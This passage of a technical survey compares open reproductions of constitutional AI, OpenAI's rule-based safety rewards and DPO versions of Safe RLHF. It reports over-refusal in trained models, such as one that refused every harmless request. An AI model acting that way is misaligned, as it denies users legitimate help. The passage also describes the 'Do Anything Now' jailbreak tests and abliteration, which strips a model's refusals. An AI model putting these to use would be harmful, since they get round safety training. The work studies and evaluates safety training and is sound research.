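Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful, which tended to go along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers prompted the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, then to rewrite the answer without it. In the new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, each using one of 16 principles picked at random.

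The researchers did this for 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had generated the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds and, to keep it useful, on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without critiques. But smaller models' revisions were less harmful when the models wrote a critique first, which matters for the open reproductions because most of them use small models.

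In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the prompt, both responses and one principle as a multiple-choice question, such as which response is less harmful. The researchers took the label from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the answers "A" and "B":

$$p_A=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

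With these probabilities as targets, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,p_A\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p_A)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=R(x,y_A)-R(x,y_B)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta=\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}$, so training moves the score gap toward a finite value. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. When they let the feedback model reason step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

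The researchers mixed the 182,831 machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the final models more harmless than both models that had only been through the first stage and models trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison with human labels is somewhat uneven because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Constitutional models trained for too long also became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

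### Hugging Face: one dataset for both steps

Hugging Face, which hosts most open models and datasets, published a complete recipe in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). It uses about 42,600 harmful prompts from HH, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model that followed instructions well and had few safeguards, answered each prompt, criticised its answer and revised it. The team used Anthropic's principles but wrote its own worked examples, partly because revisions could otherwise begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response".

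The team then split the results in half. It fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on the revisions from one half, together with UltraChat, a set of helpful conversations. It used the other half as preference data for DPO, with the revision as the chosen response and the first answer as the rejected one.

The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions whose answers a language model grades from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the fine-tuned model's score from about 6.25 to about 6.38. (The post equates this 15% with about 32,000 examples, but the fine-tuning half has only 21,300 rows, 15% of which is about 3,200.) The team attributed the rise to the revisions, which came from a strong chat model and passed on some of its helpfulness. The scores varied more after DPO but showed no sign of a significant loss.

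To test safety, the team gave each model ten harmful prompts held out of training and counted how often it avoided an undesirable answer. The team repeated the test with a safety instruction, with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character called "Do Anything Now", and with both. It also trained a sarcastic variant, modelled on xAI's chatbot Grok, by changing two of the principles.

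| Model | Prompt alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fine-tuning and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Constitutional, fine-tuning only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional, fine-tuning and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Grok-style, fine-tuning only | 9/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Grok-style, fine-tuning and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

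Ten prompts are enough to reveal a large effect but too few to measure its size. A model that failed on a quarter of such prompts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. On the plain prompts, the constitutional model and the baseline differed on five, and the constitutional model did better on all five. If the two models were equally safe, one or the other would do better on all five about one time in 16. The jailbreak result is even weaker evidence, because the models may have differed on as few as four prompts. Since every prompt asked for something undesirable, a model that refused all requests would also have scored 10/10. The MT-Bench scores make blanket refusal unlikely here, but they don't measure how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

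The two constitutional rows are identical, so the test gives no evidence that adding DPO made the standard model safer than fine-tuning on revisions alone did. DPO seemed to help the Grok-style model resist the jailbreak, but after further testing the team concluded that the DPO version was over-trained and too snarky, and recommended the version without DPO.

### NVIDIA: fresh responses, a judge and PPO

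NVIDIA took a more literal approach in NeMo-Aligner, a training toolkit that Shen and colleagues described and NVIDIA has since retired. The toolkit's constitutional AI tutorial starts much like Hugging Face's recipe. Mistral-7B-Instruct answers harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, then criticises and revises its answers. The developer then fine-tunes the base Mistral-7B on the revisions and helpful examples.

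After that the pipelines differ. In NVIDIA's version, the fine-tuned model writes several new responses to each harmful prompt. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company as Mistral-7B, picks the response in each pair that better fits the constitution. The developer combines these choices with Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness, trains a reward model on the result, and runs PPO.

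| Step | Anthropic, 2022 | Hugging Face, 2024 | NVIDIA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes revisions | Helpful-only model, up to 52 billion parameters | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Fine-tuning data | Revisions and helpful answers | Revisions and UltraChat | Revisions and NVIDIA's helpful examples |
| Responses in each preference pair | Two fresh samples from the fine-tuned model | The revision and the first answer | Fresh samples from the fine-tuned model |
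| Source of the label | Feedback model with a principle | The revision always wins | Mixtral-8x7B with a principle |
| Final training | Reward model and PPO | DPO | Reward model and PPO |

NVIDIA's version is closer to the original method, but the tutorial contains no results, so there is no public evidence of how well it works. It is also harder to run. The PPO step needs one server for the critic and reward model and another process for the language model and its reference copy. The script that builds the preference data sends its questions to a copy of Mixtral hosted by NVIDIA, which requires an access key. The code also needs the right versions of its libraries. An earlier edition of the tutorial has the same steps and settings.

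### Revision pairs and ranked pairs

Both pipelines count as ports under this report's definition of constitutional AI, in which written principles produce revisions or labels, but only NVIDIA's keeps the original second stage. The labels on Hugging Face's pairs come from the order in which the model wrote the two texts, although a DPO trainer processes them the same way as pairs ranked by a judge. A principle guides the revision, but no later step checks whether the revision is better than the original text.

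*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the assumption as an inequality. If $R$ measures how well a response fits the principles and $f_{\text{rev}}$ is the revision step, critique and revision succeed only when

$$R\big(f_{\text{rev}}(y)\big)>R(y)$$

When a revision is worse than the first answer, a revision pair trains the model towards the worse text. A judge can make mistakes too, but it compares both finished responses rather than favouring the later one by default.

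For the question of how to become a serial killer, a revision pair contrasts a detailed answer with a preferred refusal. By the time DPO starts, the model has already learned to imitate thousands of refusals and would seldom write the detailed answer. Making that answer even less likely changes little, which may be why the standard model scored the same with and without DPO.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example from a replication with Llama 3-8B, using fresh samples from the fine-tuned model. A user asks who the most effective bank robbers were. One response declines because the question would take an immense amount of research. The other warns that robbery is a serious crime and that a robber's success is no reason to celebrate it. Neither response explains how to rob a bank, so the judge has to make a finer distinction than help versus refusal. It chose the first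 response, despite the poor excuse. The choice was reasonable given that the judge was told only to choose the less harmful response, but Bai and colleagues had designed constitutional AI partly to avoid such evasive answers.

Revision pairs can also teach a model habits unrelated to safety. If revisions tend to be longer than first answers, or to open with an apology, DPO will reinforce that habit along with the improvement in safety. This risk is smaller with two fresh samples, because they come from the same model under the same prompt and so share most of its habits.

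Training on revision pairs can take little compute. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros call the shared dataset of pairs a "handy cheat" because it spares the developer a second round of generation. They ran the recipe on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, using Mistral-7B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. With compressed weights and a small slice of the data, fine-tuning and DPO each took little more than an hour. They changed only the configuration files, not the training code, but warn that installation requires a specific version of PyTorch, the underlying machine learning library. They report no evaluation, so the paper shows that outsiders could run the code about a year after its release, but not how safe the 1.7-billion-parameter model became.

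### How often small models fail to revise

Two groups have tested critique and revision without any training, which isolates the assumption behind revision pairs. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the models' existing safety training from affecting the results, they first applied abliteration, which suppresses refusals by removing one direction from a model's internal activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

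Llama 3.1-8B and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, removed much of the harm. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, usually because their critiques identified no problem. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

The models are about equally large, so size can't explain these differences, but abliteration might. It lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama 3.1 lost less than one point. Qwen2.5 may have been a capable critic before abliteration.

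Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) compare models of different sizes in *Statutory AI*, though their main aim was to replace the constitution with articles of the French penal code. A classifier assigned each prompt to one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the model then criticised and revised its answer once in light of the relevant articles. For comparison, they ran four rounds of critique and revision with Anthropic's method. GPT-5 judged what share of the responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts was harmful.

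| Model | First answer | After constitutional revision | After revision by penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

Legal texts gave better results for every model, in less than half the time. But the instruction used with them was also stricter. It ruled out harmful content even in fictional or creative contexts, which adversarial prompts often use as a disguise, so the penal code may not account for all of the improvement.

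The result for Mistral 7B is directly relevant to Hugging Face's recipe, which uses an early chat version of the same model. Critique and revision removed well over half of the harmful answers, but almost three in ten final revisions were still harmful. Gemini, the second judge, rated more than four in ten as harmful. Anyone who applied Hugging Face's recipe to these prompts would fine-tune on those harmful revisions and label them "chosen". The HH prompts are more direct, so the share of harmful revisions in the 2024 dataset is probably lower.

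Delage and colleagues chose adversarial prompts because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful answers when they tried older, more explicit collections. This suggests those collections are becoming outdated. If a current model refuses at the first attempt, both responses in its revision pair are refusals, and always preferring the second has little to do with safety.

### Collapse in the Llama 3-8B replication

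Zhang's replication went further than these tests by training a model through both stages. It combined elements of the two 2024 pipelines, using NVIDIA's kind of preference data and Hugging Face's trainer. Zhang first taught Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its answers to HH prompts, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the results. The fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o picked the better response according to one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang then used about 5,000 of these pairs to train the model with DPO.

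| Measure | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HeX-PHI prompts) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became safer, although more than 40% of attacks still succeeded. It also began to end answers by thanking the user, wishing them a great day and offering further help, then repeating these pleasantries again and again. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the decline of models trained on text generated by themselves or other models. The model had learned to repeat itself from the fine-tuning data, in which many of Llama's revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis.

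Zhang attributes the loss of helpfulness to refusals of toxic questions. However, MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, and most of the loss came in the second turn, when the model had its own first answer in front of it. This suggests that first answers that trailed off into repeated farewells may have made the second answers worse. The training mixture may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues, Hugging Face and NVIDIA all added helpful examples to the revisions, but in Zhang's description both constitutional stages use only harmful prompts.

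Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later Stanford course project, tried to fix the defect by cleaning the data. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences and broken endings from about 22,000 responses, under instructions never to make a response more or less willing to help. It cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning and the fresh responses before GPT-4o judged them. DPO then ran smoothly in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%, and the randomness of its output fell only slightly.

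Zhang regards these curves as evidence that the model no longer collapses, but the evidence is weak because a model can learn to rank pairs and still end its answers in a loop. Zhang also says the new curves resemble the healthy part of the original run's curves, but that run produced the looping model. The project includes a direct measure of looping, the share of responses whose ending repeats earlier text, but no results from it. Both cleaned datasets and both trained models are public, so anyone could run the test.

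### Is there a minimum size?

Zhang concluded from the first replication that self-improvement is an "emergent property" that appears only in sufficiently large models. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show that a size threshold exists. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the Llama result for the broader claim that the synthetic data in constitutional AI can cause collapse in smaller models.

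The rest of the evidence suggests that model size has a gradual effect. Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its constitutional data and reported no collapse. Llama 3.1-8B could revise its answers with some success, and Mistral 7B removed most harmful answers in Delage and colleagues' test, though it left about twice as many as the larger models did. Bai and colleagues also found repetitive text at 52 billion parameters, where over-trained models fell back on reassuring boilerplate. That problem came from optimising too hard against a reward model, not from stray emojis, but it shows that scale alone does not prevent repetitive text.

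A developer can also avoid this limit by giving the difficult writing to a bigger model. NVIDIA used a bigger model for the ranking, and Zhang used one for the ranking and then the cleaning. The trained model can then be small, but it is no longer improving itself. If the bigger model is a commercial one such as GPT-4o, the pipeline is also no longer fully open.

### Constitutions without critique or ranking

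*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) automates still more of the work. Its aim is to give a chatbot a particular character, and each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find thoughtful ways to bring humour into serious topics. A large teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model being trained answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the small model, using the teacher's answers as chosen and the small model's as rejected.

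In this procedure, as in Hugging Face's recipe, the label depends on how the developers produced the text, but here every pair also reflects the difference between two models. No model criticises, revises or ranks anything. Supervised fine-tuning comes last instead of first and uses 12,000 texts in which the newly trained model describes its own character or talks to a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the self-descriptions, and they credit that variety with making model collapse less severe.

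Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 characters and released the code, data and models. The final stage of training made the characters more stable. When Llama continued a conversation begun by the same model before character training, a classifier that identified the character from the response had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.79 after DPO alone. One of the characters is devoted to the good of humanity, but the experiments measure character, coherence and general ability, not how often a model gives harmful answers, so the approach remains untested as a safety method. They suggest that other developers could replace DPO with reinforcement learning, as in Anthropic's original method.

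Other projects have kept the written principles but changed other parts of the method. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to cut a list of 58 principles to 15 before fine-tuning, and found the short list effective. This fits with Bai and colleagues, who saw no clear change in harmlessness scores when they varied the number of principles, although they expected a longer list to produce more varied responses. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its open model Apertus with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

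Constitutions are also now used earlier in training. DesCho AI Safety's *Constitutional Midtraining*, a collection of data and models on Hugging Face, accompanies a paper on adding constitutional content during midtraining, the phase between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The collection includes a dataset of 2.35 million rows and models with 124 billion parameters, more than twice the size of Anthropic's 2022 models. Midtraining doesn't use preference pairs, so this use of a constitution doesn't depend on PPO, DPO or any algorithm that replaces them.

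## OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards in 2024 and the part that was released

Zhang's bank-robbery example showed how a judge given only a general principle can prefer an evasive answer. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had already criticised constitutional AI for relying on such general principles, which leave the language model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful. They instead wrote narrow rules, for example that a refusal should contain a short apology and shouldn't judge the user. A language model checks responses against these rules during training, and the results are used directly in the reward.

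The researchers had also had problems with human labels. When ranking responses to requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a mistake like this often means paying for new labels, whereas a developer can edit a written rule.

### Three types of response

The method starts from two policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types.

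| Response type | Ideal response | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help | "Give me a malware program in C++" |
| Soft refusal | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, gentle encouragement to seek help, and no harmful instructions | A user says they want to end their life |
| Comply | A complete and helpful answer | A story whose main character commits suicide |

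The "comply" type covers ordinary questions and requests that only resemble harmful ones, such as classifying a hateful sentence. Mu and colleagues included the latter in the training data to prevent over-refusal.

The response type determines whether a feature is good or bad. A soft refusal must include advice to see a professional, but the same advice counts against a hard refusal, which should be short.

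### Propositions and the grader

Each rule is built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of them, covering both substance, such as whether the response contains disallowed content, and style, such as whether it insults the user or mentions a safety policy.

A language model called the grader reads the request, the response and one proposition. Its prompt includes a description of the relevant policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. They had found that language models are more accurate at answering narrow questions like this than at rating a response against a whole policy.

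The grader was a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only to be helpful. It identified disallowed content more precisely than the alternatives. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand, marking each proposition true or false, then rewrote the grader's prompts until its answers mostly matched their labels.

OpenAI also combined the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five class probabilities add up to 1. For hard refusals, the method uses 15 propositions and the five classes, so each response becomes a list of 20 numbers. Soft refusals use 23 numbers and compliant responses use 18.

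### From propositions to a reward

The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and it is added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. For a simplified example with three propositions, suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. The grader is certain whether each proposition is true, and the weights are −3 for complying, +1 for refusing and −1 for judging the user.

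| Response | Helpfulness score | Complies | Refuses | Judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 2.0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Plain refusal | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.8 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The helpfulness scores alone rank the three responses in exactly the wrong order, and adding the rules reverses that order. The grader's uncertainty also affects the reward. If the grader gave only an 80% probability that the detailed answer complies, the penalty would be 2.4 and the total −0.4.

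PPO then uses the total as its reward. Both refusals become more likely as long as the critic predicts a reward below 0.8. Once the model improves enough to raise that prediction above 0.8, training discourages the judgemental refusal as well.

### How the weights are fitted

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to ranked examples, though a developer could also choose them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a helpful-only model wrote four responses with specified traits. When the right response was a refusal, the four were a perfect refusal, two refusals with random faults and one response with the disallowed content. The researchers used the propositions and other automatic filters to check that each response had the intended traits, and regenerated any that didn't. The perfect responses also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

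The weights minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which response $y_a$ should rank above response $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. In the example, the plain refusal beats the detailed answer by 2.5, and the judgemental refusal beats it by 1.8. But the plain refusal beats the judgemental one by only 0.7, which leaves a loss of 0.3. A larger weight on refusing wouldn't help, since both responses refuse. Lowering the weight on judging to −1.3 widens the gap to 1 and brings the loss to zero.

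Because the loss stops at that margin, the weights grow no larger than the ranking requires, and the helpfulness score can still separate one acceptable response from another. But this also ties the weights to a particular reward model. If another reward model ranked the responses identically but gave scores ten times as large, the old weights would produce totals of 17 for the detailed answer, 6 for the plain refusal and 8 for the judgemental one. The rules would have almost no effect until someone refitted the weights.

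Fitting takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop because there are at most 23 weights, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. The researchers can also test the result before any reinforcement learning by counting how often the total reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one.

### Results against two baselines

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. The first had only helpfulness training. The second was also trained on human safety labels, for which annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the models' responses to 353 prompts, 283 of them harmless, without seeing which model had written each response. A separate automatic test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

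| Model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The rules scored clearly higher than the human labels, which made the model refuse 15% of harmless requests. The model trained on human labels apologised and said it couldn't assist when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

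The lead over the helpful-only model is just 1.3 points, little more than the statistical error in the difference. This probably understates the effect of the safety training, because the first column seems to cover all the prompts, including the harmless ones, which seldom lead to disallowed content. On the WildChat test, which contains only unsafe prompts, the helpful-only model produced disallowed content 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained with rules.

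On the same test, the rules did worse than human labels, which reduced the failure rate to 0.2%. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI's announcement of the method, calls the two approaches comparably safe. That seems generous given a twentyfold difference, although both rates are far below the helpful-only model's. The F1 score gives equal weight to safety and to avoiding over-refusal, so a developer who worries more about dangerous answers might reasonably choose the human labels.

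The WildChat figures come from the same propositions and grader used in training, so they could favour rule-based training. But the three models rank in the same order when scored with Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, or OpenAI's moderation model. Rule-based training had little effect on general ability. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model, and scores on the other three benchmarks changed by less than a point.

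### The model that refused everything

The human-label baseline was a second attempt. The first model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and so got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had rated low, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety labels made up only 1% of its training data, but they were enough to make it reward refusals of harmless requests almost as much as helpful answers. To fix this, the researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 to the data as bad examples.

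A rule-based reward avoids this failure because the grader detects when the model refuses a harmless request during training, and the reward falls even if no one had included such a case in a dataset. But the comparison used only one human dataset, which needed repair, so it doesn't show how well human labels would work if annotators had been given enough bad refusals from the start.

Rules can also correct a faulty reward model. In experiments with smaller models, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data cut it by about 10 points and improved safety slightly.

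### How good the grader must be

The grader's accuracy depends heavily on its size. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes, described by training compute relative to the largest. The ranking errors below are the share of comparisons in which the combined reward was higher for a flawed response than for the ideal one.

| Grader's training compute | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
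|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A grader that got a quarter of its answers wrong still produced a reward with few ranking errors. The second-largest grader correctly judged whether a response stated an inability to comply, a central question for hard refusals, only 29% of the time. Fitting the weights probably compensates for such mistakes. A weight with the opposite sign makes reliably wrong answers useful, and related propositions, such as whether the response apologizes, supply some of the same information. The test is also fairly easy, because the responses were written to specification and filtered with the same rules.

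The difference was clearer after reinforcement learning. Models trained with any of the graders were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. A developer with a weak grader may therefore see good safety scores and miss the over-refusal unless they also test for it.

### What happens when parts are removed

The researchers ran most of their other tests on a smaller model. In their table of raw results, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in most rows, so the figures here follow the paper's text.

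| Version | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal refusal style | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set weights, from −1 to 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| The same weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| No helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 92.7 |
| No fine-tuning on ideal responses | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 92.2 |
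| Fine-tuning on ideal responses, but no rules | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

Fitting the weights improved F1 only slightly over setting them by hand, but it made a much bigger difference to refusal style. With small hand-set weights, the model avoided harmful content but almost never refused in the ideal way. Multiplying those weights by ten mostly fixed this but caused more unnecessary refusals.

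The fourth row matters most for later training methods because reinforcement learning for reasoning often has no learned helpfulness score. In this test, the rules were the only reward on safety prompts, and the model did nearly as well, though it refused slightly more harmless requests. The researchers kept the helpfulness score for all other prompts, so the test doesn't show what would happen without a reward model at all.

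Training on a higher proportion of prompts that called for refusal made the model safer but increased over-refusal. When the researchers included more prompts that called for soft refusals, the initially poor style of those refusals improved without harm to the other safety measures.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) is a small repository, about 4 megabytes in size, with an MIT licence that permits almost any use. According to its README, it contains:

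- the 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand
- the script that fits the weights
- example synthetic responses with their reward model scores
- two notebooks, one demonstrating the script and the other exploring the labelled responses

The script takes precomputed grader probabilities and reward model scores as input. It doesn't run a language model, so it can't grade a response or train a chatbot. It needs little beyond PyTorch and NumPy, and it doesn't refer to PPO. OpenAI therefore published the part of the method least affected by a change of training algorithm.

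The script also suits demonstrations better than full-scale use, because it forms every possible pair of responses before discarding pairs whose responses belong to different prompts. With four responses per prompt, 300 prompts produce about 720,000 pairs, which is manageable, but the full set of 6,700 prompts would produce about 359 million. The script sets weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to zero by default, so matching the paper's settings requires changing it to 0.05.

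The repository lacks the reinforcement learning code and the reward model. In their conference checklist, Mu and colleagues state that they "cannot provide model training code", and they cite confidentiality as the reason for withholding material. OpenAI also did not publish the rules it uses in its products. The company says rule-based rewards have been part of its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, but the policies in the paper are simplified examples that cover only a few kinds of harm.

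Those examples also describe what OpenAI used to consider good behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave its o3 model refusal training but trained GPT-5 Thinking on safe completions, an approach that focuses on whether the response itself is safe. A developer who copied the 2024 rules exactly would train a model to give the brief, uninformative refusals of the earlier policy.

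### What an outsider must supply

| Part of the method | What OpenAI published | What an outsider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and rules | Example policies, all 21 propositions and their role in each response type | Rules for the harms that matter in their own product |
| Grader | Labelled responses for testing it | A language model that labels harmful text accurately |
| Weights | Fitting script and example data | Ranked responses, scored by their own grader and reward model |
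| Helpfulness reward | Example scores | Preference data and a trained reward model |
| Prompts | Counts and descriptions | Several thousand requests, sorted by response type |
| Reinforcement learning | A description and some settings | Training code that calls the grader |

According to the paper, the released code includes the grader's prompts, but the README doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether they were released. A developer could write new prompts from the published propositions and test them on the labelled responses.

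Finding a helpful-only model may be harder. The method uses one such model to write examples of disallowed content and another to grade responses, and safety training makes most public chat models likely to refuse to write that content. Abliteration, which Chacón Menke and Tan used to suppress refusals, might solve this, though in their tests it badly damaged one model's moral judgement. The helpfulness reward is easier to build because Anthropic's public dataset includes suitable human comparisons.

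The grader also adds computation to the training loop. If the model answers each of the 5,871 training prompts once, the grader must answer about 84,000 yes-or-no questions. GRPO needs several responses to every prompt, so a group of eight would raise this to about 670,000. Mu and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure would take at most 80 days on one NVIDIA A100 processor for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or five days on 16. They suggest using GPT-4 as the grader in that case, so the developer would not have to run a large model, but the method would depend on a commercial service.

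### The search for independent versions

Searches of research papers, OpenAI's publications and the repository's public record found no independent reimplementation of the complete method. The repository had 16 forks by May 2025, but a fork is only a copy of the files, so it doesn't show that anyone trained a model with them.

The closest work to OpenAI's rule-based rewards is *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), which uses a similar style of reward for safety and over-refusal. Its scores come mainly from a guard model and have fixed values, such as 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt. The published reward has no fitted weights and no grader for separate propositions, so it does not reproduce OpenAI's method. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules automatically and uses them as rewards, but for following instructions rather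 than for safety.

No outside group appears to have tested the central result, that rules can make a model much safer with little over-refusal. A developer could run a partial test fairly cheaply by using the 518 public labelled responses to measure how accurately a current open model judges the propositions, before spending anything on reinforcement learning.

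## Safety constraints rewritten for direct preference optimization, 2024 to 2025

No other group reimplemented rule-based rewards, but several rewrote Safe RLHF's constraint for DPO within two years of its release to avoid the complicated PPO loop. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, also complain that Safe RLHF is unstable and often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. Rewriting the constraint is easy for any fixed value of $\lambda$. Finding the right value without fresh responses is much harder, and the new methods differ mainly in how they find it.

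### The best model for a fixed multiplier

Suppose a developer has already chosen $\lambda$. Safe RLHF's problem then becomes ordinary RLHF with the net reward $r-\lambda c$ in place of $r$, because the limit on cost only adds a constant. The algebra behind DPO works for any reward, so the best model is

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

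For two responses A and B to the same prompt, $Z_\lambda(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}=\big[r(A)-\lambda c(A)\big]-\big[r(B)-\lambda c(B)\big]$$

The left side is the quantity inside DPO's loss. So if the labels on a set of pairs reflect net reward, DPO will train the model towards $\pi^*_\lambda$ without a critic and without generating any text.

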